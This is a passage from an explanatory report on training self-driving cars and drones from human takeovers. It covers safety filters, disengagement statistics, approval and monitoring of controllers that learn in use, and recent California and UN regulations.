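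For each moment in the log, the software builds other paths the car could have taken over the next six seconds. It takes the driver's recorded path from 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds later and slides each one back to start at the car's present position. In the lorry example, the one-second shift starts the braking at 40 metres instead of 25. The shifted path isn't always a good one. Braking at 4.5 metres per second squared from 40 metres would stop the car 15 metres short of the lorry, and some of the shifted paths from the real logs leave the road. If a shifted path's starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second, or its starting heading differs by more than 30 degrees, the software replaces it with a random variation of the recorded path.

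The software adds the 32 paths that the deployed model proposed and three random variants of each. These help when the takeover was needless, because one of the model's own plans may be the best choice. Including the recorded path, there are 134 candidates.

A separate network, the *scorer*, learns to rank them. In ordinary driving and after a takeover, it learns to prefer the candidate closest to what the vehicle actually did. In the six seconds before a takeover, this lesson has only a tenth of its usual weight, and the scorer also has to reduce

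L = ln(1 + e^(s_r − s_a))

where s_r is the score of the recorded path and s_a is a kind of average score for the alternatives. If s_r is 2 and s_a is 1, L is 1.31, and if the scores are the other way round, L is 0.31. Training therefore lowers the recorded path relative to the alternatives. It doesn't mark any particular alternative as correct, because nobody drove one.

If another candidate path scores more than 0.1 higher than the recorded path, the software then uses it as the training target instead. It does this only in the six seconds before a takeover, where it replaced about 34% of the targets in a sample of the training data. Finally, the researchers retrain the parts of the driving model that propose and choose paths. The scorer runs on the developer's computers, so the new model needs no extra computing in the car.

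### What the rewritten targets achieved

The researchers tested the models on scenes from takeover logs that they had kept out of training. They rebuilt each scene so that a simulator could render camera and lidar views from wherever the simulated car went. The table gives the share of 587 valid scenes that each model passed. Readers can calculate the number of scenes of each kind from the percentages.

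| Scene | Number | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Rewritten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
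| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Training the model to copy the drivers directly gained 26 scenes overall, while training it on the rewritten targets gained 63. Direct copying lost five scenes with vehicles cutting in. This may be chance, but it is consistent with the concern that copying needless or late takeovers worsens driving that was already good. In one pedestrian scene, the deployed model braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian. The retrained model braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 metres per second squared, and avoided the collision.

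Ren and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method, with slightly different sets of valid scenes:

- Without the random variants of the model's own plans, success fell from 81.48% to 73.23%. With five variants of each plan instead of three, it was 78.62%.
- With only the half-second shift, success was 75.25%. Shifts of up to 1.5 seconds gave 75.93%, and shifts of up to 2.5 seconds gave the full 81.48%.
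- Without the term that lowers the recorded path before a takeover, success was 77.16%.
- Without the six-second window and the 0.1 margin, the software replaced 78% of the targets and success fell from 81.39% to 79.36%.

The first result is the most surprising, because shifting corrections earlier without the variants did no better than copying the drivers. The scorer needed a wide choice of paths, and undoing the drivers' delay was not enough by itself. The second result suggests that many corrections came two seconds or more too late, though each figure is a single result and the jump between the last two settings is oddly large. The last difference is only 12 scenes.

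Training the driving model directly to raise the scorer's rating reached 77.34%. The researchers suggest that the model drifted towards paths unlike those the scorer had learned to judge. The scorer is imprecise even on familiar paths. In a test on expert driving without takeovers, the path it chose was on average 1.56 metres from the expert's, while the best candidate was 0.33 metres away.

In the test, the other traffic follows its recorded paths and doesn't react to the simulated car. All the scenes come from takeovers, so the results don't show whether the retrained model brakes or swerves more often in ordinary traffic. Ren and colleagues name checks for collisions and valid output. A car that missed its turning could pass these checks, although navigation was the most common problem in the logs. They report no road test of the retrained model.

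The six-second window is probably too short for some of these problems. If a car chooses the wrong lane 15 seconds before a junction and the driver takes over at the last moment, the lane choice falls outside the window, and training treats it as good driving. Needless takeovers cause the opposite error, because the scorer learns to mark down the recorded path before every takeover, whether or not it was needed. The researchers don't say how many of the 11,162 takeovers were needless. If the share were near 85%, most of these lessons would be wrong. The model's own plans and the 0.1 margin limit the damage, but they don't identify which takeovers caused it.

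### Replaying the scene without the takeover

The most direct way to find out whether a takeover was needed is to simulate what the car would have done without it, which is called *counterfactual replay*. The developer starts a simulation of the recorded scene a moment before the takeover and lets the same software version keep driving. A collision in the simulation suggests that the driver was right to step in.

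Replaying a recording without the driver's takeover can mislead, because the other people in the recording were reacting to the driver. If the driver braked to let a van merge, the van still merges in the replay and hits the car, although a real van driver would have waited. A takeover that was only polite then looks necessary. A needed takeover can also look needless. If the driver swerved towards a pedestrian's side of the road and the pedestrian stepped back onto the kerb, the pedestrian still steps back in the replay, although the car has not swerved, and the car drives safely past.

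Behaviour models that react to the car avoid this error but introduce another. Zhou and colleagues point out that the simulated road users may never repeat the behaviour that caused the takeover. The developer can run the scene many times with different reactions and count the outcomes. If 30 of 200 runs end in a collision, the estimated risk is 15%, and most people would want the driver to intervene, even though the car would probably have got through. A single replay would class the takeover as needless 85% of the time.

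A replay is built from sensor data, so it also leaves out hazards that the sensors missed. It is therefore more reliable for confirming that a takeover was needed than for proving that it wasn't, and a developer should be cautious about discarding a takeover on the basis of a replay alone.

### When nobody intervenes

Drivers don't intervene in the vast majority of segments, and a developer has to decide how to interpret that. Ren and colleagues treat it as approval, using undisturbed driving outside the six-second window as a good example for the scorer.

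Treating segments without an intervention as good driving is reasonable on average. In the opening example, drivers leave about 99,400 segments alone, and only 10 contain a mistake that needed intervention. But the average hides faults that are hard to notice. Suppose the car follows the vehicle ahead too closely in 1,000 segments and drivers intervene in only 50. The training data then has 950 examples of close following labeled as good driving and 50 labeled as bad, and collecting more data with the same drivers won't change the proportion.

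Silence is also weaker evidence of approval if the driver isn't watching. The operator in the Tempe crash didn't intervene because she was looking at her phone. A developer could count silence as approval only when a camera shows that the driver's eyes are on the road, or when the driver has recently touched the controls. This would remove the clearest cases of inattention, but a driver can look at the road without judging the car's following distance.

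Leaving out stretches where the human didn't intervene avoids the problem but discards much of the training data. Bi and colleagues left out all undisturbed driving except a few steps around each intervention. In their tests, a policy that also trained on the rest improved for a few rounds and then plateaued. They don't isolate the cause, and the few useful corrections may simply have been outnumbered by thousands of ordinary frames.

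For faults that drivers rarely notice, measurements that don't depend on takeovers, such as following distance, are more reliable than either choice.

### Disengagement counts

The same problems affect disengagements as a measure of safety. The best-known figures come from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements. Claims Journal (2020) described the reports as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public, but noted that the companies questioned their value. According to The Robot Report, though, each company had to decide for itself what counted as a disengagement, and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls the result "a messy statistic". The annual reports that California DMV (2026) released in February cover more than 9 million test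 miles.

Disengagement figures are hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, noted that Nuro, which develops delivery robots and robotaxis, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and treated this as a bad sign. Disengagements rose from 103 to 244 while mileage fell, a change too large to be chance. But it could mean that the software got worse, that Nuro moved to harder streets or that its safety drivers began to step in sooner.

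The table shows how much each of these can matter by taking the 100,000 miles from the opening example and changing one assumption at a time. In the cautious intervention case, the company tells drivers to step in only when they are sure, so they catch 70% of mistakes and intervene needlessly in 0.1% of the other segments. In the easier route case, half of the miles move to motorways, where 1 segment in 5,000 needs intervention and drivers again intervene needlessly in 0.1% of the others.

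| Change | Needed takeovers | Needless takeovers | Missed mistakes | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 500 | 10 | 170 |
| Software ten times better | 9 | 500 | 1 | 196 |
| Drivers told to wait until sure | 70 | 100 | 30 | 589 |
| Half of the miles on motorways | 54 | 300 | 6 | 283 |

The real improvement in the software raises the published figure least, while the instruction to wait raises it most, even though it triples the number of missed mistakes. A company can isolate the effect of the software internally by keeping the routes and instructions fixed while it changes the software. Even then, the fall from 590 takeovers to 509 is only about 2.4 times the typical chance difference between two such counts.

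California adopted new rules on 28 April, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The new rules drop the disengagement count. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old rule covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, and "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

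California DMV's *Order to Adopt* instead requires companies to report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The monthly reports give the time, the place and a plain-language description of the cause. Companies must report every such failure, even if a simulation predicts nothing bad would have happened. This seems wise, because a replay can easily make a needed takeover look needless. The requirement begins 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on the day of adoption.

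If companies apply the definition honestly, the new count would leave out most of the 500 needless takeovers in the example. The better software would then obviously improve the count, from 90 to 9. But the company still has to decide what was a failure. A car that misjudges a gap while all its parts work normally may or may not have malfunctioned, and the company has a reason to call a doubtful takeover precautionary. Routes and instructions to drivers also affect the count.

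Neither the old count nor the new one includes mistakes that the test driver missed. The new rules partly address this by requiring a report when the automated system brakes hard on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. Hard braking means that the car slows by at least 3 metres per second and decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The report must name the type of object that triggered the braking, or state that the system recognised none. This requirement applies whether or not the driver reacts, but it doesn't cover a car that fails to brake at all.

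## Safety filters around a learning controller

A safety filter checks every command, however the controller arrived at it, so it can catch some mistakes that drivers miss. It can therefore limit the harm from a controller that has learned the wrong lesson from an override. But the filter relies on its own model of the vehicle and its own sensor readings, and either can be wrong.

### A monitor and a backup

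*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general method, which engineers call *run-time assurance*. A primary controller, which may be a neural network, an ordinary autopilot or a person, proposes a command. A monitor predicts where the command would take the vehicle. If the result would be unsafe, the filter sends a different command. Otherwise, it lets the original through.

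In the *Simplex architecture*, the replacement comes from a separate backup controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule:

u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in the safe set

u_act = u_b otherwise

u_des is the primary controller's command, u_b is the backup's command, and u_act is the command the vehicle carries out. For a delivery drone, u_b might be "brake and hover".

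A second copy of the learned controller would make a poor backup, because both copies would probably fail in the same situations. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), such shared faults are common in learned components, and a backup that uses different algorithms or sensors reduces them.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the filter again when the primary controller changes. This is the design's main attraction for a vehicle that learns in use, although it doesn't settle how much credit a regulator should give the filter. They also warn that engineers still need confidence in the primary controller. A car whose filter brakes hard every few minutes may be hit from behind, even if the filter prevents every collision with something ahead.

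The designer must also decide when the primary controller regains control. An *unlatched* filter returns control as soon as the vehicle is safe again, so a learner that repeats its bad command can make the vehicle alternate between the two controllers. A *latched* filter keeps the backup in charge until some release condition holds. This is steadier, but it creates the same handback problems as a driver's override, including integrator windup.

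### Safe now and safe later

A command can break no rule at the next step and still make a crash unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. They distinguish the *constraint set*, all states that break no rule at that moment, from the *safe set*, only those states from which the vehicle can keep following the rules.

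Suppose a car can brake at 6 metres per second squared and must stay 2 metres from an obstacle. If d is the gap and v the speed, the car is in the safe set when

v²/(2 × 6) ≤ d − 2

At 15 metres per second it needs 18.75 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 20.75 metres.

Most safe sets are harder to write down than this one. A filter can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the state the proposed command would lead to, and allow the command only if the simulated vehicle stays within the rules. The manoeuvre must end in a condition the vehicle can maintain. A car or multicopter can stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle. Because the simulation checks a limited number of moments, the designer needs short time steps or an extra margin to cover what happens between them.

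A single simulated manoeuvre also assumes that the model is exact. A *reachable set* instead contains every state the vehicle might reach, given everything the designer is unsure of. If the brakes may slow the car at anything from 4 to 6 metres per second squared, it needs between 18.75 and 28.1 metres to stop. The filter has to plan for the longest distance and brake at a gap of 30.1 metres, which on a dry road is more than 9 metres earlier than necessary.

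Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a check may reject a safe command but never accepts an unsafe one, provided that its model covers everything relevant that the vehicle and its surroundings can do. Nobody can guarantee that coverage for road traffic, so designers often settle for a weaker standard such as legal safety, which doesn't count collisions that other road users make inevitable as failures.

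Software could narrow the range of braking strengths by learning from the car's own stops. But if drivers tend to brake for themselves on wet roads, and gating discards those stops, the software would learn mostly from strong braking, and the filter would act too late in the rain.

### The barrier condition

A *control barrier function* h measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

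dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. In the simplest case, α(h) = λh, where λ is a fixed rate. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as less of it remains, and at the edge it can't shrink at all.

Consider a vehicle that approaches a stationary obstacle and whose speed the software sets directly. The gap d must stay above 2 metres, so h = d − 2. The gap closes at speed v, which means that dh/dt = −v. With λ at 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

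v ≤ 0.5(d − 2)

At a gap of 12 metres, the limit is 5 metres per second. If the learner requests 8, the filter sends 5, the nearest speed it allows. It passes a request for 3 unchanged. At 7 metres the limit is 2.5, and at 4 metres it is 1, so the vehicle slows smoothly and never gets closer than 2 metres. A Simplex filter that rejected the request for 8 would send the backup controller's command instead, which might be a full stop.

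The example assumes that speed can change instantly. A car following the limit has to decelerate at 0.5v, which is a comfortable 2.5 metres per second squared at 5 metres per second. But at a gap of 62 metres, the limit is 30 metres per second. With brakes that deliver 6 metres per second squared, the car would need 75 metres to stop, so it would crash at a speed the filter allowed.

For vehicles that control acceleration, designers apply the condition twice, using what Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, call a high-order barrier. With rates of 0.5 and 2 per second, the limit on acceleration a is

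a ≤ h − 2.5v

With 10 metres of margin, a car travelling at 4 metres per second may hold its speed but not accelerate, and a car travelling at 5 metres per second must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. The designer still has to check that the brakes can deliver any deceleration the formula requires.

A safety filter has to account for disturbances as well as braking. Suppose a drone uses the simpler speed limit, and a steady tailwind that its model leaves out adds 1 metre per second. The margin h then shrinks at 0.5h + 1 metres per second. Starting from a gap of 12 metres, the drone breaks the 2-metre minimum after 3.6 seconds and keeps drifting towards the obstacle. If the designer knows that the wind never adds more than 1 metre per second, the filter can subtract 1 metre per second from the speed limit to keep the drone safe. In calm air, however, the drone would then stop 4 metres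 away instead of 2.

An adaptive barrier tries to avoid this compromise by estimating the wind during flight, but it can mistake a pilot's input for wind. Suppose a pilot uses the stick to hold the drone 1 metre per second below the speed the autopilot commands. If the software interprets this as a headwind, it will raise the speed limit at 12 metres from 5 to 6 metres per second. When the pilot lets go in calm air, the drone will approach the obstacle just as it did in the unexpected tailwind. An adaptive filter therefore needs gating, or a measurement of the pilot's input, at least as much as an adaptive controller does.

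### What the learner should record

Suppose the learner requests 8 metres per second, the filter sends 5 to the vehicle, and the log records 8 as the action taken. A learner that models the vehicle's response will then estimate that the vehicle reaches only 62.5% of the requested speed. On an open road, where the filter doesn't intervene, the learner will request 12.8 to get 8, and the vehicle will travel at 12.8.

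When the filter reduces a reinforcement learner's chosen speed from 8 to 5 as the vehicle approaches an obstacle, the learner wrongly treats the result as evidence that driving at 8 earns a reasonable reward and causes no crash. It also can't distinguish 8 from 10 or 20, since the filter reduces all of them to 5.

Krasowski and colleagues compare four kinds of training record. The table shows each kind for this example, with a reward of 1 point per metre travelled in one second and a penalty of 0.5 points for each metre per second that the filter removes.

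| Record | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 8 | 5 |
| Request with penalty | 8 | 3.5 |
| Executed action | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 8, and separately 5 | 3.5 and 5 |

Logging only the request can work with on-policy algorithms if the filter stays the same. These algorithms adjust the policy using the actions it outputs, and they can treat the filter as part of the environment. But training doesn't discourage the learner from requesting 8 metres per second, so it comes to depend on the filter. If a sensor later misses an obstacle, the car will drive at it at that speed.

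Logging the executed action links each outcome to the action that caused it. This suits off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning and follows the same logic as logging an interruption as a replaced action. However, the learner gets no information about the blocked request, so a neural network may overestimate the value of 8 and keep requesting it.

A penalty discourages the request directly, but its effects are hard to predict. In Wasif and colleagues' tests, the penalty made a car drive faster. With a very cautious filter, it could instead teach a car to drive much slower than safety requires.

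Recording both the requested action and the executed one seems the best choice for an off-policy learner, since the first entry marks the request as bad and the second describes what the vehicle did. Developers have often chosen otherwise. Of 13 general-purpose methods in Krasowski and colleagues' survey that change an action after the learner has chosen it, five record only the request, six record the request with a penalty, and two record the executed action.

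The third option is to let the learner choose only among safe actions, which researchers call *action masking*. Suppose the learner chooses among speeds of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 with probabilities of 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 20%. The mask removes the last two speeds and scales up the remaining probabilities, so the learner picks 0 or 2.5 with a probability of 25% each and 5 with a probability of 50%. The chosen action is then always the one executed, so the log can't record one in place of the other. A Q-learner must also take the maximum in its target over safe actions only.

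Masking requires the software to work out all the safe actions at every step, while a filter needs to check only one. If the software can verify just a few actions in time, the learner has little to choose from under masking and learns poorly. Filters can also distort exploration. If a learner tries speeds evenly between 0 and 10 and the safe limit is 5, a filter that picks the nearest safe speed will send exactly 5 half the time, so the learner gets far more experience at the limit than at any one speed below it.

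Krasowski and colleagues tested the options on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, and all the methods kept both systems safe. Replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, not necessarily the nearest, worked best on average across five learning algorithms, and adding a penalty improved training further. These were small tasks with good models, so the ranking may not hold for a car in traffic.

The log should record both the learner's request and the executed command, whatever the learner trains on, so that the developer can see how often the filter intervened.

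### Pre-approved gains for a hovering drone

*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of restricted choices to a whole controller. The learner picks one of 81 sets of feedback gains every 0.1 seconds but never commands the motors. An ordinary controller uses those gains to fly the drone.

Approving each set separately would not be enough, because switching between two stable controllers can be unstable. Tsai and colleagues therefore looked for one quantity that works for all 81:

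V = zᵀPz

where z lists 14 tracking errors and P is a fixed matrix. V resembles the height of a ball in a bowl. At the edge of the approved region, none of the 81 settings lets V rise, so the drone stays inside however the learner switches between them. The learner can even choose at random while it explores. An earlier design from the same group, which Zahed, Tsai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control*, held each setting for a minimum time to prevent rapid switching. With a shared V, the proof no longer needs this rule.

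The proof assumes that the model matches the drone exactly, that the motors never reach their limits and that there is no delay. It also covers only tracking errors, so it could still hold for a drone that follows a path into a wall.

All the tests took place in simulation, with learning switched off after training. The drone never left the approved region in 700 runs that matched the model, including some that started close to the region's edge. The learned choices gave an average hover error of 10.9 millimetres, a modest improvement on the 13.3 millimetres from a fixed middle setting, which was just as safe.

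In a test with a sensing delay of 60 milliseconds, the learner with approved gains stayed safe in all 200 runs, while one with an unapproved library stayed safe in only 2%. But the unapproved library also contained higher gains, which combine badly with delay, as they do in the pilot model, so the test can't separate the effect of approval from that of gentler gains. At 100 milliseconds, no controller stayed safe.

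An override could also violate the conditions of the proof. The guarantee applies only if the drone starts inside the approved region, and a pilot may fly it far from its planned path. Before taking back control, the software would have to check V or move the planned path to the drone's current position.

### A small quadrotor in turbulent wind

Pan and colleagues tested an adaptive barrier on a real 38-gram quadrotor. The drone had to stay 1 metre from a central point while following a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres, so the filter had to keep pushing it outwards. A fan blew turbulent air across part of its path at 18 kilometres per hour. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position, and a laptop calculated its commands 100 times a second.

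A neural network learned the difference between the predicted and actual motion, and the barrier used its estimate. In one version, the network learned during the flight from the last 10 seconds of data. In another, the researchers trained it beforehand on 350 seconds of flight data. The table shows how much of the time the drone was too close to the centre in the parts of the circle where the wind had the most effect.

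| Filter | Time in violation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier, no wind | 0% |
| Ordinary barrier | 31.1% |
| Barrier that learns in flight | 35.3% |
| Barrier trained beforehand | 15.9% |

Learning in flight made violations slightly more frequent. The worst violation was also deeper, with h falling to −0.55, compared with −0.34 for the ordinary barrier. After the first minute, the drone with the learning barrier flew closer to the boundary on average and varied less. Pan and colleagues count this as successful adaptation, though a steady path near the boundary isn't necessarily safe.

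The delay in learning probably explains much of this. In a separate timing test, training a network of the size used in flight took about 1.3 seconds. At roughly half a metre per second, the drone would travel 0.65 metres in that time. The stream of air was about 0.55 metres wide, so the drone had usually left it by the time the software had learned from the wind.

Unlike a barrier with a fixed allowance, Pan and colleagues' method needs no advance limit on how strong the wind can be. But its protection depends on the accuracy of the network's latest estimate, and Pan and colleagues leave even a probabilistic guarantee to future work. The pre-trained version did best here, but it had already flown in this wind. In a simulation where the disturbance kept changing direction, it was in violation 68.5% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the ordinary barrier.

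### A faster drone with a softer limit

The drone that Ren, Zhu and colleagues built, which went from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flight, has a weaker kind of protection. Its software stretches or compresses the time allowed for a fixed path by a factor α. It chooses α to make the following sum small:

λ_speed α + λ_safe × (penalty for tracking errors above a threshold)

The first term rewards faster flight. The second is a penalty that is close to zero while the drone follows its path well and grows as the predicted error passes the threshold, which was 0.35 metres in the simulations. The software therefore speeds up until the two terms balance, close to the threshold.

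A barrier filter would refuse any command that broke its condition, whereas a penalty only lowers the score for large errors, so a big enough reward for speed could outweigh it. The prediction also depends on a model that the software learns from recent flight. Each update took about 9 seconds on a ground computer, and at 7.3 metres per second the drone could cover up to 66 metres in that time. A separate hard limit capped how fast the software could tell the drone to rotate, but it doesn't keep the drone away from obstacles.

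The approach still worked well in the conditions that Ren, Zhu and colleagues tested. They added a 60-gram weight to the 192-gram drone and clipped its propellers, and in each case the tracking error fell sharply after one update. Motion capture gave the drone accurate position estimates throughout. A drone outdoors would rely on less accurate estimates, and errors in them could make its tracking look better than it was.

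### When the person and the filter disagree

A filter can check a person's commands as well as a learner's. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

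The system had priority when the pilot could do nothing. It deliberately acts late so that it doesn't interfere with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. A conscious pilot can cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick.

Letting the filter act first and a person cancel its interventions is often better than giving either side permanent priority. Suppose that in 100 disagreements the filter is right 60 times and wrong 40 times because of a faulty sensor. If the filter always has priority, 40 disagreements end badly. If the person always does, 60 do. If the filter acts first and the person cancels 90% of its wrong interventions and 10% of its right ones, 10 end badly. But people can cancel that many wrong interventions only if they understand what is happening and have time to undo it.

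Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down because a sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches, but it started again five seconds after they let go. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped other automatic trim on the 737, did not stop MCAS.

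MCAS changed the aircraft's path against the pilots' efforts because it acted on a wrong sensor reading. It did not learn, and Boeing designed it to adjust how the aircraft handled rather than to filter dangerous commands, but any filter could fail in the same way. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors, normally lets MCAS act only once each time the readings rise, and limits its effect to what pilots can counter with the control column. The same limits would suit a filter that can act against a person.

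The order of priority is simpler with a learned controller, because a trained person should be able to switch it off at any time. In December 2022, learned agents began flying the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, and in 2023 one flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent but did not need to during the dogfights. The agents had learned in simulation, and developers changed the software between flights, so these flights don't show how a safety pilot would cope with an agent that learns in the air.

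The flights also show the limits of relying on a safety pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, it takes about 1.1 seconds to cover the distance, and even an alert pilot needs about one second to react to an alarm. An automatic limit therefore has to prevent a collision at that range. The safety pilot is better suited to stopping an agent that has been behaving oddly for some time.

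The driver and the filter often have different information. The driver may have seen a pothole that the sensors missed, or the sensors may have detected a van in the driver's blind spot. A filter could therefore set looser limits for the driver than for the learner. In the worked example, raising the driver's rate from 0.5 to 1 per second raises the driver's speed limit at 12 metres from 5 to 10 metres per second. The driver could then go at 8 metres per second, a speed the learner would not be allowed, and with good brakes the car would still need only 5.3 metres to stop.

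A remote operator should probably be given less freedom than a driver because of the delay in the data link. One remote operator drove a Tesla robotaxi into a fence at 8 miles per hour. The filter in the worked example would have begun to slow the car about 9 metres from the fence, if its sensors had detected it.

If a filter changes a person's command, the log should record both the original command and the one the vehicle carried out. Suppose a driver takes over and asks for 12 metres per second, and the filter reduces this to 10. A learner that imitates the driver's request will learn to ask for a speed the filter blocks, while one that imitates the executed command will treat the filter's choice as the driver's. Until someone has reviewed the scene, it is safest to use the data only to learn how the vehicle responded to the command for 10, not how it ought to drive.

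## Approving and monitoring a system that changes

Regulators normally approve a particular version of a vehicle's software. A controller that learns in use becomes a new version with every update, so its developer has to show that the approval still applies after the controller changes.

### Why evidence doesn't carry over

Suppose version A of a car's software has driven 100 million miles with 100 injury crashes, or one per million miles. Version B has driven 100,000 miles without a crash. B may well be safer than A, but at the usual 95% confidence level, its record is also consistent with up to 3 crashes per 100,000 miles, thirty times A's rate. A car that updates itself after every trip collects only a few miles of evidence on each version.

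A's record is not a reliable guide after an update, because even a small update can have a large effect. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies collision-avoidance software that compresses a huge table of advice for pilots into a neural network. In the best designs, the network reproduces at least 97% of the table, and a small backup table stores the correct advice for the rest. The researchers can check every entry, so the combined system makes no errors on the situations in the table.

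Suppose such a table has 1 million entries and the network gets 30,000 of them wrong. An update corrects 1,000 of these and introduces 500 new errors. The network is now more accurate, but the combined system has gone from no errors to 500, because the backup table lists only the old network's mistakes. The developer can rebuild the backup table before releasing a new version, but a network that kept learning in flight would need a new backup table after each update.

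Some evidence remains valid after an update, including tests of the brakes, the sensors and any safety filter that the update didn't change. A developer can also run both versions on a million logged scenes and review only those where their plans differ. But the log contains the situations that the old version encountered, so if the new version passes closer to parked cars, for example, it will encounter situations that aren't in the log.

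### A safety case for online learning

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a safety case as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For a fixed version, the main claim is that this version is acceptably safe. If the system learns online, the developer has to claim that every version the update rule can produce is acceptably safe, or that a check will catch any unsafe version before it controls the vehicle.

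The first claim is realistic if learning changes only a few numbers. If a steering gain can vary between 1.4 and 2.6, engineers can test the car at both limits and at several values between them. Twenty such numbers have about a million combinations of highest and lowest values. The drone policy that Ren, Zhu and colleagues trained in flight has 65,536 weights between its two hidden layers alone, which is too many to test across their ranges.

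For a policy like this, the developer has to limit the behaviour instead. The learner could choose only among controllers approved in advance, like the 81 sets of gains for a hovering drone, or a safety filter could check each command. The software could also cap how far the learned policy's command differs from the one the approved policy would have given in the same situation.

Any such cap has to limit the total change from the approved version, not just the change from the previous trip. If each trip may move a car's braking point by half a metre, thirty trips can move it from 60 metres before a red light to 45. In the earlier example, this left the driver one second less to notice a failure.

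Developers need to test the update rule separately, on deliberately bad data. The data could include a hand resting on the wheel, a late swerve, a radio receiver that repeats the pilot's last stick position, and a crash under a remote operator's control that is labelled as the car's own driving. Developers also need to examine the controller throughout each simulated learning history as well as at the end. If 1,000 such histories produce no unsafe controller, up to 0.3% of histories could still produce one. In a fleet of a million cars that learn separately, that could mean up to 3,000 unsafe cars, even if the simulated histories were a fair sample of real ones.

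Separate learning also makes monitoring harder. Suppose learning goes wrong in one car in 1,000 and makes it crash ten times as often. The fleet's crash rate rises by only 0.9%, which nobody would notice. The developer therefore has to watch each car's learned values and driving instead of relying on crash totals.

Following distance is one promising measure. The European Commission tested it on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, following distance would rank the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare two versions of a system across a fleet, but poor as an alarm for a single car. If one stretch in 10,000 leads to a crash, and the measure flags 80% of those and 20% of the normal ones, about one alarm in 2,500 precedes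 a crash.

Rollback restores the approved values when monitoring finds a problem. It also has to remove the data that caused the bad update, or the system will learn the same error again. If the steering gain estimate jumps from 2.6 back to 2 in the middle of a bend, the steering command rises by 30%, so the software should wait for a straight road before restoring the value, or change it gradually.

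UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, already requires that a vehicle be able to return to the previous software version or enter a safe state after a failed update. But this requirement covers updates that fail to install, not learned updates that install correctly and make the vehicle drive badly.

An investigator who wants to know whether learning contributed to a crash has to reconstruct the controller as it was at that moment. The log would need at least the following:

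| Entry | What it allows an investigator to do |
|---|---|
| Software version and learned values | Rerun the controller that was driving |
| Learning active, paused or rolled back, and why | Check that gating worked |
| Commands from the system, the person and the filter, and the command carried out | Explain the vehicle's motion |
| Who controlled steering and speed, on board or remotely | Separate the policy's mistakes from a person's |
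| Data used in each update | Find out where a wrong lesson came from |

Most of this takes little storage. Ten four-byte numbers recorded 100 times a second fill 14.4 megabytes an hour, and a copy of a policy with 70,000 weights takes about 0.3 megabytes. Camera recordings used for updates take far more, so a developer may have to keep only those that changed the policy noticeably.

### The UN rules for automated driving

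On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted one set of technical requirements in two legal forms. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139 passed by consensus, with three abstentions. It is now Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The United States, China and the EU voted for it, but it doesn't bind carmakers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start adopting all or part of such a regulation into national law, and must explain why if it can't.

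The twin document, UN Regulation No. 185, is stronger because countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. It is still a draft. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.
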